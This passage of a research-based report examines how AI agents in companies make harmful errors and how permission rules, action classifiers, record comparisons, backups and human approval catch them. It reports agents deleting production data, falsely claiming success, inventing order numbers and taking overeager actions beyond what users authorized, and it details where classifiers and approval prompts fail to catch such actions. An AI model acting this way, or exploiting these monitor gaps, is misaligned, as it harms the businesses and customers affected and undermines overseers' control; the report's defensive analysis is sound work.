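| Level of autonomy | Records | Share with actual harm | Share from security disclosures and research demonstrations |
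|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 92% |
| Acts only with approval | 25 | 8% | 92% |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 69% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 44% |

Most records about assistants came from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and researchers usually disclose a weakness before it hurts anyone. The low share of harm in these records is therefore weak evidence that assistants are safe. When Kumar and colleagues used their full catalog and gave every autonomy level the same mix of sources, the shares of records involving harm became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. They conclude that the registry can't identify an effect of autonomy. Their employer sells agent security, so this conclusion doesn't obviously serve its interests.

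There is better evidence that autonomy makes failures more severe. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University sorted 695 incidents into 12 types of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, but the high-autonomy cases included irreversible actions and harm to people who had never used the agent. Autonomy therefore seems to affect how far the harm spreads and whether it can be undone, though it's unclear from these reports whether it also makes errors more frequent.

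The rebuilt incidents support another part of Cyera's claim. Differences between the incidents, including their tasks and environments, explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained 2%. But the experiment didn't vary how much autonomy the agents had, and all five models were fairly recent. Older or weaker models repeated 23 incidents that none of the five repeated, so capability does matter, but it seems to have reduced some of the risk rather than caused it.

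### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

Surveys can include incidents that never became public. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 65% of organizations had at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. The alliance, a nonprofit industry group, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells tools for managing the identities of agents and other software, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

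| Reported consequence | Share |
|---|---|
| Data exposure | 61% |
| Operational disruption | 43% |
| Unintended actions in business processes | 41% |
| Financial loss | 35% |
| Delays in customer-facing or internal services | 31% |

The published summary doesn't specify whether these are shares of all respondents or only of those that had an incident. If the latter, about 40% of all organizations had data exposed and 23% lost money.

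"Incident" is also a broad term. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* describes the incidents as cybersecurity incidents caused by the use of agents, which could include an attack, a leaked password or an agent's own mistake. A five-minute delay could count the same as a lost database. The survey therefore doesn't show that 65% of organizations suffered from confident errors. Only 13% reported fully autonomous agents, while 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier ones.

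Data exposure leads this list, whereas deletion leads Cyera's. The respondents' jobs may explain some of the difference, because security staff are more likely to hear about a leak than about a wrong credit limit. Another Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, put the share with a security incident at 47%. The 18-point gap between two surveys from the same organization suggests that wording or sampling matters a lot.

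A smaller survey by the alliance gives a rough idea of how many companies use each kind of agent. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, 67% of the organizations surveyed used agents to automate tasks, 52% for research, 50% to write code and 41% to run infrastructure. Coding agents were no more common than research agents, so the number of companies using them can't explain why they dominate the incident reports. They might dominate because they take more actions, but the survey didn't measure that.

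### Evidence by industry

The best recent evidence by industry comes from finance, where researchers can check an agent's figures against a known answer. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting invoices, from ten invented companies. Each model tried each task eight times. Experts had listed about 14 requirements per task, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of them on average. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts.

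Data entry, the closest match to unsupervised record changes, was not much easier. Claude Fable 5 met 58.6% of its requirements. The 2.6% figure suggests that a company can't assume an agent will repeat a correct result next month. It doesn't mean that agents get 97% of ordinary bookkeeping wrong, because the test is deliberately hard, with contradictions planted in the files, and one missed requirement rules out a perfect score.

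Better models make different mistakes from weaker ones. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) examined why agents produced financial spreadsheets with wrong final figures. Some agents counted a full monthly salary twice a month, and others used simple interest when the instructions called for compound interest.

| Cause of the wrong figures | 12 Claude and GPT agents | 8 other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions or poor professional judgment | 85% | 52% |
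| Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet | 13% | 47% |

The Claude and GPT agents failed on fewer tasks overall, but they misread instructions and misjudged accounting practice no less often. Such errors can be hard to catch with automatic checks, because a broken formula may produce an error message, while a working formula based on the wrong interest rule produces a plausible number. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), whose tests included GPT-6 Astra, recommends using agents as assistants under professional oversight.

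A wider test, *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), gave agents 420 office requests in a simulated organization with 75 employees. The requests covered finance, human resources, legal affairs and four other business functions. To pass, an agent had to give the right answer and leave the database in the right state. Pass rates across 124 combinations of model and software ranged from 22.6% to 76.4%, with a median of 67.9%. A failure could be a wrong change, a missing change or a wrong answer, so harmful record changes must be less common than failures.

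In Advani's tests, described earlier, customer service agents falsely claimed success in about 10% of airline and retail cases. Only 5 of the 199 public incidents in the Texas A&M catalog involved customer-facing agents. Two of those 5 were fabrications, compared with 6 of the 199 overall. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but invented facts would plausibly matter more when an agent's main job is to give people information.

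There is much less evidence on agents that take actions in health care and law. The Australian investigation concerns access to health data, not patient care, and *OfficePrism* tests contract administration in a simulated company, not legal advice. *AI's most dangerous answers are the ones that are 95% right*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief executive of the compliance company Enhesa, describes a plausible legal failure in which a model finds the main regulation but misses a separate rule that also applies. A reviewer finds that everything in the answer is true, and the company learns about the other rule when a regulator fines it. The article gives no measured rate for such errors, and Enhesa sells regulatory expertise.

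### Are deletions or silent errors the larger risk?

The argument that deletions pose the greatest risk rests on documented harm. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused files. Among the cases where the reports showed whether recovery was possible, 40% involved a permanent loss, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to fix. A deletion can also threaten a company's survival, which a year of small billing errors usually can't. Billing errors are often easy to correct once found, and many come to light in the normal course of business, for example when a customer disputes a bill.

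The risk may be greatest with silent errors, which incident reports tend to leave out. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, later in 10% and never in 8%. But users wrote most of these reports and could only report harm they had noticed. The unnoticed cases came from security researchers. In the same study, overwriting or altering files was slightly more common than deleting them (44% compared with 39%), and a file with wrong contents is harder to spot than a missing one.

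Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their data undercount failures that leave no trace. They list 65 deletions and 23 cases of hidden corruption, but hidden corruption is the more common failure if it is less than about 35% as likely as deletion to become public (23/65). With the chart's figures, the threshold is 42%.

Experiments also suggest that silent errors accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, using reversible edits. For instance, a model would split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back. A perfect model would reproduce the original ledger, so any difference was an error.

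In a study of 19 models, the three best preserved 94% to 97% of the content after two edits, but only about 75% on average after 20. Python code was the main exception, as 17 of the 19 models handled it without loss. Giving models basic tools for editing files and running code didn't help. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and no person checked the documents between edits, so losses in a real accounts department could differ from 25%. An agent that changes one database field at a time also has fewer chances to damage other content than one that rewrites a whole document.

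Such errors can also spread from one agent to another, and many companies would struggle to trace the source. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a survey commissioned by the security company Aembit, found that 68% of organizations could not clearly tell AI agents from humans.

The dispute depends on how much silent errors cost, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year that an agent deletes something important, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. Suppose its agents also change 500,000 records a year and get 0.5% of them wrong, and routine checks catch half of those errors. The remaining 1,250 silent errors are the larger expected loss if they cost more than $16 each on average. That is more than a misspelling costs, but it may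 be far less than the cost of a wrong credit limit.

Even if silent errors cost more on average, a small company might reasonably worry more about deletions. It could absorb $20,000 in billing mistakes spread over a year, but a sudden loss of $1 million might put it out of business.

Deletions seem to be the larger risk for a company whose agents can reach both production data and its backups. Once the company has fixed that, silent errors are probably the larger risk, because the remaining deletions can be reversed while wrong records keep accumulating. Halamish and Tokarev expect a similar shift across the industry, from obvious deletions to hidden data corruption, as basic controls improve and agents become more capable.

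Existing incident records are not enough to determine where the risk is greatest. Kumar and colleagues found too little information in their sources to analyze financial losses or whether the damage was reversible. To find out, companies would have to check a random sample of agent actions, including those nobody complained about, against evidence outside the agent's own system, such as bank statements, signed contracts or confirmation from customers. For each error, they would need to record the job, the number of accounts affected, the date someone found it, and the cost after repair. To measure an error rate of about 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, a company would have to check roughly 15,000 actions. It would also need a similar sample of employees' work for comparison, since employees make unnoticed errors too.

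Serious deletions are too rare for one company to measure this way. An insurer or regulator could collect reports of them from many companies, along with the total number of agent actions in each job, and calculate the rate for each job.

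## Which technical checks can stop or undo a wrong action?

A company can check an agent's action before it takes effect and check the result afterward. Each check uses different information, so each can catch different mistakes. The table shows the checks in the order they would run, applied to the kettle refund with the invented order number. In this example, the agent may issue refunds of up to 100 euros.

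| Check | What happens to the 64-euro refund |
|---|---|
| Access rights | It passes, because issuing refunds is the agent's job |
| Format check | It passes, because the number has the right format and the order exists |
| Limits on amount and rate | It passes, because 64 euros is below the limit and it is only one refund |
| Trial run | The preview shows another customer's name, but nothing compares it with the name of the customer who wrote |
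| Approval gate | It never reaches a person, because few companies would hold so small a refund |
| Action classifier | It probably passes, because the customer did ask for a refund |
| Comparison with the customer's record | **It fails, because the order belongs to someone else** |
| Backup and rollback | The company can correct its records but can't pull back the money |

Only the comparison with the customer's record tests the fact that the agent got wrong.

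### Access rights and separate test systems

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access rights its task needs. A refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds, but not to delete orders. These limits hold even when the agent reaches a wrong conclusion. If PocketOS's agent had held a credential that worked only in the test environment, its request would have failed and the production database would have survived. A separate test system gives the same protection, as the reconstruction of the Replit incident showed.

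Coding agents often work in a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer. By default, OpenAI's agent Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but has no network access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, reports that in a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 needed permission to go beyond it.

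Access controls cannot stop mistakes that an agent makes within its permissions. For example, an agent allowed to update credit limits can still enter the wrong amount.

These limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that each new capability in a sandbox needs configuring, and that some tasks need access that breaks the isolation. Users tend to loosen limits that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started with permission prompts switched off.

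### Fixed rules, amounts and rates

A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, however sure the agent is. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends such rules because a language model can "hallucinate harmful actions with complete confidence." The AWS service checks each tool call at a gateway outside the agent's code.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* happens to use refunds as its example. The rule lets one named user issue refunds, and only below $500. (The accompanying text says "$500 or less", but the code would refuse a refund of exactly $500, so fixed rules can contain mistakes too.)

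The rule checks the user and the amount but not the order. A company could also check that the order exists, has been paid for and has not already been refunded, but the other customer's order could still pass all of these checks.

Rate limits reduce the damage from mistakes that an agent repeats quickly. In Mayer Brown's example of the agent stuck in a loop, every $100 chair would pass a $500 limit, but a limit of 20 purchases an hour would cap the first hour's loss at $2,000. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), warns that an agent can also make one wrong decision worse by taking further actions based on it. The consulting firm Thoughtworks therefore recommends limits on transactions and their speed, plus a stop mechanism that the agent can't rewrite.

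Slow errors get past these limits. The misread discount rule in the earlier loss calculation produced 50 wrong invoices a day, a volume that looks normal for the business.

The main drawback of rules is that they also block legitimate work, such as a large refund that a customer is owed. Giving the agent a clear reason for the refusal can reduce this problem, because it can do more with "this order was refunded in March" than with "denied". Pysklo and colleagues found that runs in which an agent looked up the correct value after an error tended to score higher, while runs in which it repeated the same call tended to fail.

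### Trial runs

A trial run shows what an action would change without making the change. A database can often carry out a command provisionally, count the affected records and then cancel the command. If an employee asks an agent to remove one duplicate account and the trial run shows 5,000 deletions, even a simple program can block the action.

Claude Code has a narrow check for commands that could discard a programmer's unsaved changes. Before such a command runs, the software gives the reviewing model the current state of the project so that the model can identify what would be lost.

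Trial runs are good at catching actions that are much too large. They are less useful when the size is right but the target is wrong, unless somebody knows what the preview should show. They can also leave out effects in other systems. For example, a preview of the equipment assignment from *World of Workflows* would look fine even though the assignment makes an employee lose her security clearance.

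A company cannot fully test some actions in advance. It can preview an email or a payment, but not how the recipient will respond. Developers also have to build a preview for each tool, and records may change between the preview and the action.

### Approval gates

An approval gate holds an action until a person or a rule allows it. It is most useful for irreversible actions, and Halamish and Tokarev of Cyera think gates would prevent most deletions.

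It matters where the company sets up the gate. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes three ways to hold back an action in Claude Code.

| Boundary | What it does | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask" rule in the settings | Prompts the user each time | The reviewing model can't approve the action itself |
| "Deny" rule in the settings | Blocks the action | Neither the reviewing model nor a user's request can override it |
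| Instruction in the conversation, such as "don't push until I review" | The reviewing model blocks matching actions | It can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation |

An "ask" or "deny" rule for database changes would have been firmer than Lemkin's code freeze on Replit.

A company won't put a gate on an irreversible action that it believes it can undo. For example, a Railway customer who knew only about the 48-hour delay on the dashboard might have seen no need for a gate.

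Gates can also take a lot of staff time. Approving the 800 irreversible calls a day calculated earlier would take about 27 hours at two minutes each. People who get many such requests also tend to approve them without much thought.

### Claude Code's auto mode

An action classifier is a separate model that reviews a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Not every agent has one. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that their safety controls ranged from almost none to several layers.

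In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier makes most of the decisions that users used to make by clicking "approve". Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that it is now the default on every plan. The user's "ask" and "deny" rules apply first, and the remaining actions fall into three tiers.

1. Actions that only read, such as searching files, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Auto mode ignores very broad permissions.
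2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including operating-system commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter, biased toward blocking, produces only a yes or no. If the filter flags an action, the model evaluates it again with step-by-step reasoning before deciding.

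The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, mainly to defend against attacks. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, which go beyond what the user would approve.

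This design makes some hallucinations hard to detect. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or invented it.

The classifier partly makes up for this by treating whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. The classifier blocks the cancellation because the user never named that job. This works for a programmer, who can name the right job. A refund agent has to look up the order whenever a customer forgets the number, so the same rule would block correct refunds along with wrong ones.

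Anthropic tested the classifier on tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real overeager actions. The figures are self-reported.

| | Harmless calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Because the sample had only 52 actions, the true rate of wrongly allowed actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

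Suppose that a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day and that 100 of them are dangerous. At these error rates, the classifier would stop 83 dangerous calls, let 17 through and block about 400 harmless ones. A wrong block usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

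An independent test gave much worse results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests that made clear what the user wanted but left the target, reach or risk of the action vague. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, partly because 36.8% of all changes were second-tier actions (file edits inside the project), which the classifier never reviewed. Among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

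Ji and colleagues note that their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the workload was deliberately difficult. But vague requests, such as a manager asking an agent to "clear out the old test accounts", are common in companies. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

In August, Anthropic published newer results of its own. A research vendor slipped one clearly dangerous command into the permission prompts of 1,053 paid testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers rejected 13.6%. The test covered obvious dangers, not the vague requests that Ji and colleagues studied.

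Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of those with manual approval. This comparison is weaker because users choose their own mode and may use manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

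### Cursor's Auto-review and OpenAI's version

The coding tool Cursor has a similar classifier, which Gomes and McPeak describe in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. It differs from Anthropic's mainly because it can open project files before it decides. The command "python script.py" could be harmless or destructive depending on the script, so the classifier reads it.

Cursor tested the classifier on 6,122 labeled examples taken from about 12 hours of work by its own developers. It added invented cases, such as an agent that touches production data, because the worst actions rarely turn up in normal use. Unlike a fixed rule, the classifier can give different verdicts on the same case, so Cursor also ran the same cases repeatedly to find unstable verdicts, such as an action that was allowed six times and blocked four times.

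Cursor reports that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. The share of all actions it blocks must be lower, because most actions never reach it. A block doesn't always interrupt anyone, because the agent gets an explanation and can often find a safer approach.

OpenAI's classifier for Codex reviewed the 720 actions that needed to leave the sandbox. It approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found another way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

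| Self-reported figures | Claude Code | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 0.4% of harmless calls | About 4% of reviewed actions | About 1% of reviewed actions |
| Interruptions | Not given | About 7% of chats | 3 per 10,000 actions |
| Dangerous actions wrongly allowed | 17% of 52 real cases | Not given | 9.7% of invented overeager cases |

These numbers can't show which classifier is best, because each company used its own cases and counted something different. Cursor's figures measure only how rarely its classifier interrupts, which doesn't show whether it stops wrong actions, since a classifier that allowed everything would never interrupt.

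Developers have reason to keep interruptions low, because people bypass a check that is slow or raises too many false alarms. For this reason, OpenAI accepted a somewhat lower catch rate in a separate tool that reviews code.

### Why a second model may repeat the mistake

A classifier helps most when it doesn't make the same errors as the agent. To measure how far models' errors overlap, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs where the correct choice was known. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors.

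If two models each have an error rate p, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each model's error rate p is 8% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in about 4.8% of cases, so the second model catches only about 40% of the first one's errors, instead of the 92% it would catch if errors were uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues also counted 7.7 times as many shared errors as independence would predict.

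Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. The researchers estimate that n judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between judges. By this formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A group of ten judges, built from five smaller models with two sets of instructions each, was equivalent to about 3.5.

Buying the second model from another company may not solve the problem. Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between Google's own Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, but so do more accurate models. In the newer study, the errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. But small models make many more errors of their own. A mixed group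 of eleven models voted correctly on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is more encouraging and closer to the work of checking agents. Three leading models judged whether agents had met specific requirements, and their errors overlapped by just 20.6% in coding and 16.1% in research tasks. If overlap is the number of errors both models made divided by the number either made, a second model would repeat about a third of the first one's errors in coding, compared with about 60% on the answer pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge.

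None of these studies measures how often a classifier approves a wrong action that an agent has proposed. They compare judges with each other, so the rate for a refund agent and its reviewer could be higher or lower.

Two models can also agree because they have the same bad information. A reviewer that reads the same overnight customer list as the shipping agent will confirm the old address, even if the two models come from different companies.

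### When does low confidence help?

A company could let an agent handle the cases it is sure about and send the rest to a person. This works only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and the studies described earlier found that agents are often little better than chance at ranking their own work by how likely it is to be correct.

Suppose an agent issues 1,000 refunds, 20 of them wrong, and staff can check the 100 with the lowest confidence scores. The table shows roughly how many wrong refunds they would find, assuming the scores of correct and wrong refunds follow bell curves of equal width.

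| How well confidence ranks the refunds (AUROC) | Wrong refunds found, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 (no better than chance) | 2 |
| 0.58 (GPT-5.2-Codex reviewing its own patches) | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 14 |

At 0.58, selecting by confidence gives the company almost no advantage over a random sample, which would also give it an unbiased estimate of its error rate.

A weak signal is less useful when the stakes are high. Daniel Vaughan's blog post *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) reports on a paper that tested several model reviewers on software patches. When wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were weighted equally, the reviewers accepted 58% to 68% of patches and reduced the average loss. When a wrong acceptance was weighted ten times as heavily, every version of the system rejected every patch. At that ratio, the act-or-stop rule accepts a patch only if the probability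 that it is correct is above 10/11, or about 91%, and the reviewers couldn't separate good patches from bad ones well enough to reach that threshold. A company in that position might as well send every case to a person.

Escalating low-confidence actions is therefore most useful where a company has tested the ranking on its own past cases and mistakes do fairly little harm. Checking for specific warning signs may work better. A program could hold any refund whose order number appears in neither the customer's message nor a database result. This would stop the invented number in the kettle case, but not a real number that the agent copied from the wrong customer's file.

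### Comparing records before and after

An agent can report a refund that never happened or fail to mention a change it made. A company can check what changed without relying on the agent's account by comparing its records before and after the action. Agent-Diff, a benchmark that Pysklo and colleagues published in February 2026, makes this comparison in replicas of office software.

1. The software saves every table in the copied system before the agent starts.
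2. The agent carries out the task, for example by creating a calendar and inviting a colleague.
3. The software saves the tables again and lists every record that the agent added, deleted or changed.
4. It compares this list with the changes that the task should produce.
5. Any change that the task doesn't explain fails the run, apart from details such as timestamps.

The fifth step catches side effects. If an agent created the right event but also deleted another one, a test that looked only for the new event would miss the deletion. The agent that falsely claimed to have created a shared collection of files failed because the comparison showed no such collection. Without documentation for the software, nine models, all now old, passed between 29% and 76% of the 224 tasks.

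In the kettle case, the expected change would be one new refund on an order belonging to the customer who wrote in. The agent instead refunded somebody else's order, so the comparison fails even though the payment went through and the agent reported success.

The comparison has to take the customer's identity from a source other than the agent, such as the account she logged in to. Otherwise, the agent could supply the other customer's name along with his order number, and the two would match. If the company can't tell who wrote the message, it has no record to compare and should send the case to a person.

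Once the company has written the rule "the order must belong to the logged-in customer", it can run this part of the comparison before the payment and stop a refund that breaks the rule. The full comparison is still useful afterward because it can reveal changes that nobody thought to write a rule about.

Comparing an agent's changes with the expected ones will be harder in a company than in a benchmark. Agent-Diff's tasks come with a list of correct changes, whereas a company has to define the expected result for each type of request. That is manageable for refunds but difficult for "clear out the old test accounts". Employees and customers also change the same records while the agent works, so the company would need a log of which changes each agent made. The comparison covers only the company's own systems, so it can't show whether a customer received an email or whether a returned kettle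 arrived in the post.

### Logs, backups and rollback

To undo a wrong action, a company needs to know what changed and what was there before. With a log that stores the old value of each record, it can reverse one wrong credit limit without changing anything else. A full backup is better for restoring a deleted database, but it works poorly for errors that go unnoticed for a while. If an agent has entered wrong prices for a month, restoring last month's backup also erases a month of correct orders.

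Claude Code's undo function can reverse only some of the agent's changes. Before each user request, the software saves the state of the files it edits so that the user can return to an earlier point. According to Anthropic, this reverses edits made with the agent's own editing tools, but not changes made by operating-system commands or, in most cases, by subagents. The software also deletes a session's saved versions, by default about 30 days after the last one was saved. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control.

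Any time limit like this works better for errors that people notice quickly. People usually notice a deleted file within days, but a wrong customer record may go unnoticed until every backup with the correct value has expired. Keeping old values for longer takes more storage and can conflict with privacy rules on deleting customer data.

Backups also need separate access rights, or one request can delete them along with the database, as happened at PocketOS. A company should test a full restoration from time to time, since an untested backup may be incomplete.

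In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI agents, according to Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*. The guidance advises organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency, as quoted by the website AutoKaam.

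A company can make payments partly reversible by delaying them. If it held each refund for 24 hours, it could check the refund against the customer's record overnight and cancel any mistakes, but every honest customer would wait a day longer. Without the delay, the company has to ask the stranger to return the 64 euros, and it still owes the same amount to the customer who returned the kettle.

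## How much can human supervisors catch?

Technical checks can pass some decisions to a person, such as whether to allow a large refund or a deletion. Whether that person stops a wrong action depends on what they can see, how long they have to decide and how many decisions they have to make.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements for human supervision. A human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. One way to review results is to check a sample of finished work. The table applies the three arrangements to the kettle refund.

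| | Approval of each action | Supervision of a running system | Review of samples afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The next action, often as one command or a short description | A live view, progress messages and alarms | Finished work, the log and any outside evidence |
| Time available | As long as the agent can wait, but often only seconds in practice | From the first sign of trouble until the action takes effect | As long as the company will pay for |
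| Errors that get through | Actions that look normal on their own | Fast actions and errors that raise no alarm | Everything outside the sample, and any harm already done |
| The kettle refund | The employee sees a 64-euro refund on an existing order and approves it | The payment goes through in seconds and nothing looks unusual | The reviewer may notice the wrong name, but the money has gone |

In a survey reported by the marketing trade publication PPC Land, 38.1% of teams required approval for every action, 52.6% let agents take some actions without it, and 4% required none. These settings don't show how carefully anyone reads the approval requests.

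### Does a 93% approval rate show carelessness?

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of auto mode. The company says that constant prompts cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But it doesn't report how many of the prompts should have been refused, so the approval rate alone doesn't show how often users miss a bad action.

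Suppose two reviewers each get 1,000 requests, 70 of them wrong. One reads every request, and the other refuses 7% at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 930 | 930 |
| Wrong requests refused | 70 | About 5 |
| Correct requests refused | 0 | About 65 |

Both have an approval rate of 93%. If only 10 of the requests were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so a rate of 93% would mean too many refusals.

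The security newsletter Resilient Cyber also argues that the 93% is a sign that approving each action doesn't fit how people work with agents, rather than evidence that users are irresponsible. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, participants described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A company should therefore be wary of automating a type of action just because employees have always approved it, since they may have stopped reading the requests.

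A better test is to plant requests that are known to be wrong. When Anthropic did this in the August experiment described earlier, its paid testers rejected only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. That is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, although people may take more care with their own projects than with a paid test.

### What people miss at an approval prompt

Reviewers can also miss an error because the approval request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks for permission to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, but the approval request doesn't show that the agent built the file from the raw invoices the user wanted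 to keep private.

In the study, 80 unpaid volunteers judged requests like this one. Each used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
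| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they had more information, but reading it took time. The benefit of stating the combined effect is less certain: after adjustment, doing so reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface.

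In the kettle case, the error would be obvious to a supervisor if the prompt included the result of the record comparison described earlier, but hidden if it showed only the order number and the amount.

Asking people for approval less often should in theory help them concentrate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

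| Arrangement | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | About 40% |

The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants in that group for approval, so they could have refused every one. Cutting the number of prompts by almost half didn't raise the share they blocked. The people who set their own rules mostly chose "ask me" (114 of 140 rules), then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

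However, the experiment is a weak test of fatigue because approving all 18 actions took an average of 142 seconds, far less than a working day of prompts. Some approvals may also have been sensible. Of the 34 people asked about every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, perhaps because they welcomed the help. Without that action, the share blocked rises from about 60% to 68%.

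There is little direct evidence on longer periods. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets 300 and approves a dangerous action among routine ones, but its results come from modeling, not tests on people. Reports from users suggest that frequent approval prompts lead people to turn them off. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 cases in which coding agents misused files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files.

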